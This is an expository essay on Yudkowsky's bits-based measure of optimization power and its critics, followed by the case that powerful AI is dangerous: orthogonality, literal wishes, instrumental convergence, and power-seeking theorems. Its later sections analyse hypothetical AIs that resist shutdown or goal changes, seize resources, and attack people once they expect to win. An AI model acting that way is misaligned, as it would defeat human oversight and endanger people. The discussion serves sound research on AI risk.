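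The preference ordering can be just as uncertain. If a coin is tossed 30 times and some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Hanson commented on *Optimization* that almost any behaviour could be explained this way unless the range of possible preferences is narrow. Yudkowsky answered that saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the full description of what happens, even after counting the bits needed to state its wants. Stating a preference for one particular sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. A preference that stays the same over many occasions can shorten it, because it helps to predict what happens on each of them.

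Even with a known preference, a high score may not be evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a case in which any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Judging the evidence requires knowing how likely the result is both with and without an optimizer.

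### Luck, brute force and easy puzzles

The measure applies to outcomes, regardless of how they came about. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, a winning ticket scores 23.7 bits through luck alone. Averaging over many attempts removes the effect of luck, since the average ticket scores almost nothing.

Brute force is harder to exclude. The best of 2<sup>20</sup> (roughly a million) random draws will typically be about a one-in-a-million result, so it scores about 20 bits. An engineer who finds an equally good design by understanding the problem also scores about 20. A reader of *Optimization* complained that if the measure ignores time and resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system in its actual situation, including its hardware and deadline. A system with a year to act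 that begins a thousand-year search may achieve nothing and score zero.

Blind search is limited because a score of 100 bits corresponds to about 2<sup>100</sup> random draws, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion draws a second. Very simple methods can reach the same score if they build on earlier successes. Someone who wants 100 switches on can try each in turn and leave it in the better position, which takes 100 steps and achieves 100 bits. Natural selection also builds on earlier successes. Yudkowsky put the number of trials in natural selection so far at 10<sup>44</sup>. That many blind draws would yield about 146 bits, barely enough to pick out one particular stretch of DNA 73 bases long. He used the same distinction between blind and cumulative search to answer people who thought his talk of improbable designs sounded like creationism. A rabbit is far too improbable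 to come from shaking a box of atoms, but selection keeps the chance mutations that work and adds to them for billions of years.

A reader called Toby raised a different objection in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up essay: a task worth more bits can be easier. If the task is to output ten million identical binary digits, only two sequences qualify, all 1s and all 0s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. If the digits must instead form a music file that sounds nice, far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet writing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that print the same digit ten million times.

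Yudkowsky replied that printing identical digits looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once, without noticing the work their own mind has done. Somebody who could only submit random sequences and hear "good" or "bad" would find the identical digits harder than the song. He concluded that what impresses people is more complicated than optimization power and has to be built out of it. Another commenter answered that printing identical digits becomes the easier task again if the tester gives graded feedback instead of a yes or no.

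Both are right about what they describe, but Toby's example is still a serious objection to using the score to show how capable a system is, because the number of wrong answers is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a right one. One task might be to find the 64-digit binary number that gives a particular total when added to another. A second might be to find the only solution to a logical formula with 64 yes-or-no variables. Each task has one right answer among 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, so success at either scores 64 bits, though a child can learn to do the first and the second can be extremely difficult.

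### Efficiency, generality and wealth

To account for brute force, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". His earlier formula was efficient optimization, and the new one also requires a system to get results in many kinds of situation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Evolution also works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it works through trials in the real world instead of reasoning.

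Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted this definition in *Intelligence Explosion* to discuss machines without relying on human-centred ideas of intelligence. Muehlhauser's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) again offered "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, but conceded that it was imprecise.

Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and political power, which also let people achieve things that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that he had never equated intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. Wealth adds to what an agent can achieve, so the richer of two equally intelligent competitors will usually win, but intelligence is how well an agent uses what it has. This is a satisfactory answer about intelligence, but it leaves wealth as a source of raw power, so that, as Armstrong put it, an idiot king has more optimization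 power than a brilliant peasant.

Hanson was not satisfied with dividing by resources and suggested that Yudkowsky use a production function. Economists use this kind of formula to calculate, for example, a factory's output from its labour, machinery and materials, and to work out how much an extra worker would add if the machinery stayed the same. For a mind, the inputs might include computing power, time, data and features of its design. Hanson thought it would be difficult to group many different tasks and inputs sensibly and to decide which of those features count as intelligence.

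In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded most of the criticism. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives both the same score, 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Because bits are logarithmic, a program that draws at random gains only one bit when it doubles its draws, so it would go from 40 bits to 41. Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" and said that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no ranking.

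But Yudkowsky doubted that production theory could do better. Economists can add up a factory's output because one tonne of steel is as good as another, whereas a second copy of a computer file adds almost nothing to the first. They can compare unlike goods by market price, but that relies on other people's valuations, and stupid traders will produce stupid prices. Prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of the whole economy. Yudkowsky wanted to recognise intelligence by observing a system from outside, without assuming its goals or how it ought to value its own memory and processing time. Data on the economic value of a high IQ didn't help either, because they cover only differences among humans.

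Hanson still thought that even an incomplete production function is closer to reality than a ratio. His argument about division was the stronger one. His proposal also suits a practical question about danger, namely how much more a given AI could do with ten times the computing power or money. But it still requires a measure of what the AI does, which Yudkowsky tried to provide with bits.

### Ambition and gambles

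Armstrong accepted that the measure concerns what a system achieves in practice, but he found several problems with it. One is that the score depends on how close the system gets to its own highest goals, regardless of how ambitious they are. For example, a system might want to write a brilliant sonnet and succeed. If it instead wanted to write the sonnet while located in the Andromeda galaxy, it would probably fail and so score lower. Yet the second goal would plausibly make it more dangerous, because the system would have a reason to gather the means for an intergalactic journey. Armstrong considered measuring a system's power against people who try to stop it, but a formidable system with a nearly impossible goal would still score low. He thought the difference between the scores with and without opposition might be more informative.

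Adding irrelevant possibilities to the outcome space can also raise the score. Armstrong developed an example from a point by Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure. An agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10<sup>10</sup> possibilities and scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits, although the agent still prints 0.

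Averaging bits can also mislead when results are uncertain, because bits depend only on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. Take eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits, and the outcome with utility 4 scores 1 bit. A fifty-fifty gamble between the best outcome and the one with utility 4 averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the best outcome had utility ten trillion instead of 7, the ranking and the scores would stay the same, but the gamble would be enormously better than the second-best outcome. If the second best then had utility ten trillion minus one, getting it for certain would be far better than the gamble, and the scores would still be unchanged.

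### Legg and Hutter's alternative

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure that uses amounts of reward instead of a ranking. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The LessWrong Wiki, a reference site kept by the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays, relates this to his definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization.

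Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, sets out the formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ step by step, and after each action it gets an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value in that environment, *V*(π, μ), is the weighted average reward that it can expect over time. Its intelligence is the sum of these values over all environments that a computer could simulate, each with its own weight:

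*V*(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ).

Here *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the total.

The formula is general by design, and it handles gambles properly because it takes the size of rewards into account. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter argued that changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, though they warned that it could change how two agents compare. Hibbard proved that the effect can be extreme. For any environment, such as noughts and crosses, one can design a language in which the single digit 1 is a complete program for it and every other working program must begin with a long string of zeros. Noughts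 and crosses then has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of everything else can be made as small as one likes. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its score at noughts and crosses.

Giving all environments equal weight doesn't solve the problem. Hibbard showed that if all finite environments of the same size that never return to an earlier state count equally, every agent has the same intelligence. In such a collection, the past carries no information about the future, so learning is useless. A sensible measure has to favour environments that resemble the real world, and somebody has to choose them. Hibbard suggested using programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language, with numerical operations, because physical laws are largely numerical. The choice of environments affects Legg and Hutter's measure much as the choice of baseline affects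 Yudkowsky's.

Their measure also scores an agent on goals that come from outside, because the environment supplies the reward, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to compare systems by how well each achieves its own goals. The formula does not penalize the use of computing power, so an agent that needs more memory than the universe can hold may rank first.

Weighting by program length can, however, repair part of Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose that a 200-bit program can print the ten million 1s in Toby's puzzle. If the baseline is the output of a randomly chosen program instead of random digits, that sequence has a probability of at least 2<sup>−200</sup>, so printing it scores at most 200 bits instead of nearly ten million. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, has noted that Yudkowsky's definition with this baseline is essentially the same as one version of her own measure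 of goal-directed intelligence, the version that ignores the amount of computation used. The scores become much more sensible, but no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, and the scores still depend on the choice of programming language.

### The search for a better formula

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to give optimization a unit, as Claude Shannon had done for the once vague notion of information. They restated Yudkowsky's measure with an explicit default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. An action with uncertain results gets the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

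They wanted the measure to take account of how much better one outcome is than another. But utility numbers are partly arbitrary. Doubling them all, or adding 10 to each, describes the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A good measure should therefore give the same score for any of these equivalent sets of numbers.

One attempt measures utility upwards from the worst outcome and bases the score on the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the achieved one. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the best accounts for two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Suppose a fourth outcome is added, worth −1,000 but with no chance of happening. Measured from this new worst case, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, so the best accounts for only about a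 third of the total and its score rises to 1.58 bits. The article claims that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes, but by its formula the score moves towards Yudkowsky's original figure. Either way, an impossible event should not affect how much an agent has achieved.

They also examined John Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the world, using a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. The number of bits still depends on the arbitrary scale of utility, so it isn't the natural measure it seems to be. Each extra bit corresponds to exactly one extra unit of utility, so doubling the utility numbers doubles the bits.

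Three months later the group listed formal conditions for a measure of optimization. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should cause only small changes in the score. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant should have no effect. The score should be zero if expected utility stays at its default level, and higher expected utility should always mean a higher score. If an agent randomizes between two actions, the score should be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. The group proved that any measure meeting all these conditions must be expected utility, with a suitable choice of scale and zero point. Such measures exist, but they add little to expected utility, and the group had also hoped for a measure that would yield new insight. The proof doesn't rule out a measure that does this and meets all the conditions, but the group took it as fairly strong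 evidence that one of the formal conditions should be dropped.

Yudkowsky's measure breaks several of the conditions. Suppose there are three equally likely default outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action is certain to lead to the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is 0.58 bits. Another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. This second action scores higher, at 0.79 bits on average, even though its expected utility is only 2.

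Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, suggested a measure that drops the averaging condition and keeps the others. It is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would make the expected result at least as good as the one the agent achieved. An agent that changes the world drastically for a tiny improvement scores low, because a small change to the probabilities would have been enough for the same improvement. The idea is promising, but it also requires a default distribution.

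Altair thinks the failures with gambles are less serious than they look. In his view, optimization is simply movement up an ordering, as in natural selection, and only agents that choose between uncertain prospects need utilities. But a ranking alone causes difficulties even without gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers a system whose state changes over time. With only a ranking, one can't average the states along the system's path and has to pick one, such as the worst or the median, which is an arbitrary choice. A system that is usually in good states but occasionally collapses could rank above or below a steadily mediocre one, depending on which state the analyst picks. Numbering the states from the bottom up would allow averages, but the essay calls this an unjustified hack.

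### Bits and stakes

Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* shows that bits do not measure stakes. In it, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit of optimization power, because half of the possible settings are at least that good. Solving Toby's puzzle takes almost ten million bits, though nothing important depends on it.

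In investing, a result worth few bits can produce one of the largest fortunes in the world. In a discussion thread on Yudkowsky's essay *Intelligence in Economics*, a commenter estimated that in 50 years Warren Buffett had used no more than a few bytes (a byte is eight bits) of information beyond what the market average had available. The estimate is rough, but its size is believable. An investor who finished in the top half of the field every year for 50 years would have a record worth 50 bits, or about six bytes, if the years were independent.

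Bits measure how rare a good result is, but the stakes depend on how much better it is than the alternatives. Suppose that half of the available plans for a project have a 99% chance of success. Picking one of them takes one bit, and a further hundred bits of skill can improve the chance by at most one percentage point. An AI that found a plan vastly rarer than any human plan would gain almost nothing by it. In other projects, a few bits may make the difference between failure and success.

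The one-bit switch looks like a counterexample to Yudkowsky's remark that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future can't do much harm. He could reply that the one-bit figure leaves out the work of getting control of the switch. If people guard the switch, and the default chance of the AI getting control of it is one in a billion, then getting control and setting it the right way takes about 31 bits. If people hand the AI the switch, setting it takes only one bit. The same disaster can therefore require many bits or few from the AI, depending on how much people did beforehand to give it control, so someone trying to prevent the disaster would find it more useful to know who can reach the switch.

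If a system repeatedly gets results worth 100 bits against a realistic baseline, luck and blind search are not credible explanations. Something in the system selects for those results, and an observer who knows its preferences can expect more of them. This feature of optimization worried Yudkowsky. But even a very high score for solving puzzles isn't enough to conclude that a system could cause a catastrophe. That would require results from the world at large, obtained while people were trying to prevent them.

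Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly outside small formal domains, and he treated it as an ideal that practical measures might approximate. So the measure can't provide a number of bits above which an AI becomes dangerous. It does allow a cautious comparison. If two systems have the same preferences, resources and opponents, the one that reliably gets better results by those preferences has more optimization power. An argument that this power will lead to catastrophe still needs a premise about what the system prefers, as does the argument in Yudkowsky's example that a powerful AI will build giant cheesecakes.

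## Why almost any goal was thought to make a powerful optimizer dangerous

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom supplied that premise without predicting any particular goal. They argued that nearly every goal a powerful AI might have would lead it to do much the same dangerous things. Their argument, which is spread over several essays and papers, has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not determine goals. A very capable AI could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
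2. Human values are complicated, and a goal that somebody chooses without great care will leave out something people need.
3. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve with more resources, continued existence and an unchanged goal, so an AI will seek these things whatever its final goal is.
4. A strong enough optimizer will get them even if people try to stop it.

If all four are true, a strong enough optimizer will probably take what people need to live, unless somebody has got its goal right.

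Writers who cared a great deal about goals therefore came to treat power as the measure of danger. The chance of a catastrophe is the product of three factors: the chance that an AI is powerful enough, the chance that such an AI has a wrong goal, and the chance that it then pursues that goal at people's expense. Premises 1 and 2 raise the second factor, and premise 3 raises the third. If both are 0.95, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.9 times the chance that the AI is powerful enough, so it depends almost entirely on power. If engineers usually got goals right and the second factor were only 0.1, an equally powerful AI would be about a tenth as dangerous.

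The early writers acknowledged that an AI's goal is irrelevant to its danger only by default. Omohundro's drives hold "unless explicitly counteracted". Premise 3 supplies the motive that the argument about giant cheesecakes lacks. The early writers also expected a powerful AI with the right goals to do enormous good. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that one that values only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build.

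### Intelligence and final goals

The first premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and do it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, quote Mark Waser's claim that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, cited the fact that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, replied that the explanation may lie in human brains and societies, which a machine need not resemble.

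Bostrom argued more generally that a machine could be highly intelligent without having moral goals. David Hume held that people act only when they have a desire as well as a belief. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. And even if any fully rational agent would be moral, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

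The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system can't store a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A more serious limitation is that the thesis only covers what is possible. It rebuts the argument that an AI will be kind because it is clever, but it doesn't show that an unkind AI is likely. The early writers relied on premise 2 for that.

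### Wishes carried out to the letter

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which has great power over events but no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you connect it to a coin and set it to reset on tails, you will only see heads. You can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1%, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

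Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't reach her. You show the pump her photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. The pump also has a regret button, and it almost always resets a future in which you press it. But if a falling beam kills you before you reach the button, the button can't trigger a reset.

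You could add to the wish that your mother must be alive, then that she must not be badly hurt, and so on, but each condition leaves out something else you care about. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality. The pump suits his purpose because it has only a target and the power to hit it, so nobody can blame the result on malice or stupidity.

The conclusion is too strong for modest wishes. The pump only changes the odds, so it favours whichever way of granting a wish was already most likely. If you asked for your mother to be on the pavement, firefighters would probably carry her out, because that happens more often than an explosion that leaves her there. The wish in the story goes wrong because it rewards every extra metre of distance. An incomplete goal becomes more dangerous the harder something optimizes for it, which is a reason to worry about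 optimization power in particular.

Muehlhauser and Helm applied the same reasoning to moral philosophy. In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They named it the Golem Genie after the creature in Jewish folklore. In some stories, the golem does exactly what it is told, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

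A powerful optimizer told to maximize pleasure may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience there is. If told to minimize human suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone. Human desires are hard to satisfy because they are inconsistent and conflict between people, so an optimizer told to satisfy them would find it easier to rewire every brain so that people want only to lie on the ground. Rules are no better, since a rule against harming anyone gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

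The genie causes trouble because it can reach its goals by methods nobody expects and because it takes its instructions literally. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a "machine superoptimizer", their name for a superintelligent machine, would have both properties. They expected it to be literal because common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations, which a designed mind need not have. But a designed mind could still have common sense, and an AI that learned from human behaviour might well acquire something like it. They were considering an AI whose goal is a utility function over states of the world, and they explicitly set aside the reinforcement learners of their day, programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward.

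The early writers argued that an AI with common sense would understand that nobody wanted the gas main to explode, but by premise 1 it might not care. The thought experiments therefore show that a short, exact statement of human values is hard to write, but not how often an AI that understands people would end up indifferent to them. Muehlhauser and Helm did not consider the problem hopeless. They recommended research on ideal preference theories, which are based on what people would want under better conditions, such as if they knew more.

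### Means that serve almost any end

Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* by arguing that even a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because more computers would improve its play.

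Omohundro argued that such systems would also seek to improve themselves, act rationally, protect their utility functions from change, avoid fooling themselves with fake measures of success, and use resources efficiently. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because not doing it would interfere with those aims. He restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that certain means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

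An AI with almost any final goal would have a reason to keep that goal. If an AI designed to make paperclips had its goal changed to making staples, there would probably be fewer paperclips. Its original goal would therefore give it a reason to resist the change, even if people were trying to correct a mistake. Bostrom thought this motive was more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself and doesn't need any particular copy to last.

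Even an AI with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gave the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. Another check might raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%, and better instruments might raise it further. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the AI will keep acquiring resources if it loses nothing by doing so and has nothing better to do. An AI that cared only about its home planet could likewise use the rest of the galaxy to build computers and defences.

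Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal if storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might not try to become more intelligent if it can get reliable advice. A latecomer might find that rivals already hold all the resources. Bostrom also admitted that nobody fully understood how the reasoning changes when several powerful agents compete. The argument for unlimited acquisition is therefore clearest for a single superintelligence that has no serious opponents and can expand easily.

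### Whether to attack

An AI that could use more resources might still do better by trading for them. Carl Shulman, in *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010), examined when the drives would lead an AI to attack people and when it would cooperate instead. An agent that maximizes expected utility compares what it can expect from each course. If it would win a fight with probability *p*, it attacks when

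*p* × *U*(victory) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(defeat) > *U*(cooperation).

Suppose an AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and cooperation at 0.3. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 30%. That chance rises with its power, so an AI that cooperates while it is weak can turn to attack once it is strong, even if its goal stays the same. Cooperation is also worth less to an AI that expects people to turn it off or alter its goal.

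The value of cooperation to an AI also depends on its goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would gain so much more from the whole accessible universe than from a share of one planet's economy that even a small chance of victory might justify the risk of attacking. But if an AI's wants are easily satisfied, and people can offer it 99% of what it could ever get, it will attack only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. So unless victory is practically certain, the danger depends on how much the AI wants as well as on how powerful it is.

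Bostrom, citing Shulman, noted that agents able to change their own goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals with one another. People can't do the same, and an AI would keep a deal with them only while it found the deal worthwhile or if it had really changed its goal. Bostrom described an AI that wants to calculate decimals of pi and behaves well because that serves its goal. Once it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn".

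### A model of resource seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize premise 3 mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with several possible states. An agent acts in every region at each step. Its actions can use up or produce resources, and having more resources never reduces what it can do. The agent values the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of those values. It always follows the best plan available.

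Their main theorem concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose that taking resources from the region yields more than it uses, and that the agent can use the surplus to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. For example, if the worst outcome in the region would lower the agent's utility by 5 units and using the resources elsewhere would raise it by 6, the agent takes them.

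They illustrated this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 0000, and people live in another that reads 1010. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, so it gets two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits, it gets four. If it instead values 1s in the people's region even more than in its own, it changes the 0s there and leaves 1111. In both of these last two cases, the agent destroys the pattern 1010, which the people may have cared about.

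In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, plentiful resources elsewhere don't make the ones on earth worthless to a powerful AI. This counts against the view that such an AI would simply ignore us. Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are so plentiful that it would have no need to compete with people for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cited estimates that each square metre of land gets around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 10<sup>8</sup> joules in living matter. An agent with no preferences about the earth would leave this energy alone only if taking it would use more resources than it provided. The model also allows for trade, but only while trade brings the agent more than force would.

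The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged, and much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. The agent in effect knows everything relevant about its universe and always finds the best plan. It is outside the world it acts on, so nobody can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. People appear only as part of a region whose responses the agent can predict. The model therefore supports premise 3 only for an agent that already satisfies premise 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not claim that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They suggested building systems that don't maximize a utility function, or choosing a function that gives the right incentives for the places where people live.

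### Power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a result that covered most goals. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An agent moves among a finite set of states, gets a reward in each, and chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

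"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defined the power of a state as the reward that an agent starting there could expect to collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent therefore has more power when it has more options, and very little when it is switched off, because it can't then move to any other state.

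"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" works out what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, an agent might have to end up off, in room A or in room B, and care only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to give these three states rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 alternatives to being off, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who survives can reach thousands of such long-run outcomes, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids immediate death, even if the rewards are nothing like the game's own score.

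Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to their results. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas real learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the results extend from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower other agents. They also noted that designers usually try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random, though it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

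### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) found a gap in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom moved from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue those means. Thorstad replied that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Yudkowsky's complaint about giant cheesecakes is similar, but here the unexplained step is from finding power useful to seeking that much of it.

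Thorstad then argued that Turner and colleagues had mostly proved a tendency to avoid shutdown. That tendency would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try. Their definition of power doesn't explain this either, since it means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales also seeks power in that sense.

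His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is harmless, like counting sheep. In the example with two rooms, suppose Dreamland has 98 states. The highest reward now falls inside it in 98% of the arrangements, so by the same counting method most agents would choose to go there. If so, engineers have an easy way to make most agents harmless. But if the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the 98 states hardly differ, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do, and the original result about shutdown is also in doubt.

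The objection succeeds against the counting argument, but the older argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on counting. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because it can't fetch coffee from either. This reason comes from the robot's goal, not from rearranging rewards among states. But this reply works only if the robot wants something in the outside world, and averaging over arbitrary rewards was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

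Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to preserve what is right in the idea while assuming less about the environment. In his framework, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that leads to final outcomes. It has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he gave it a random utility function that doesn't favour any outcome in advance.

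Suppose one path lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose among A, B and C. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it must take the second path. Otherwise both paths are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the more powerful path with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3. This is only a tendency, but if one position widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money might by improving its chances at whatever it tries, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney showed that, with a little idealization, survival and free information fit the same pattern.

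In real choices, one option rarely keeps open everything the other does. Moving to Paris, for example, opens some possibilities and closes others that moving to Tokyo would have kept open. Tarsney proved that no measure of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options, so in many situations instrumental convergence yields no prediction unless one knows what the agent wants. He argued that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would give an agent nearly every option that any other path offers, so almost any goal would favour pursuing it.

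Tarsney's result suggests a second reason to focus on power. A system close to overwhelming power could do more harm, and whether it tried to take control would also depend less on its goal than it would at ordinary levels of power. However, the result applies only to agents that maximize expected utility. Tarsney was sceptical of the argument that all sufficiently optimized agents must do so, and said he wasn't sure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe.

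### Goals that come from training

A random utility function represents an observer's ignorance, not how engineers make an AI. The early writers often had in mind a seed AI whose goal is a separate part, so one can imagine it planning brilliantly in pursuit of a carelessly written goal. In deep learning, by contrast, the same training that makes a network capable also shapes whatever goals it has, and much of that training consists of material that people wrote or answers that people preferred. One might therefore expect a network's goals to become more acceptable as it becomes more capable.

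Thorstad defends a version of this objection. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours to test drugs faster. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, a language model he called far from the best, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave moral reasons. He concluded that such systems don't need a perfectly worded goal, because they understand what people mean by an imperfect one.

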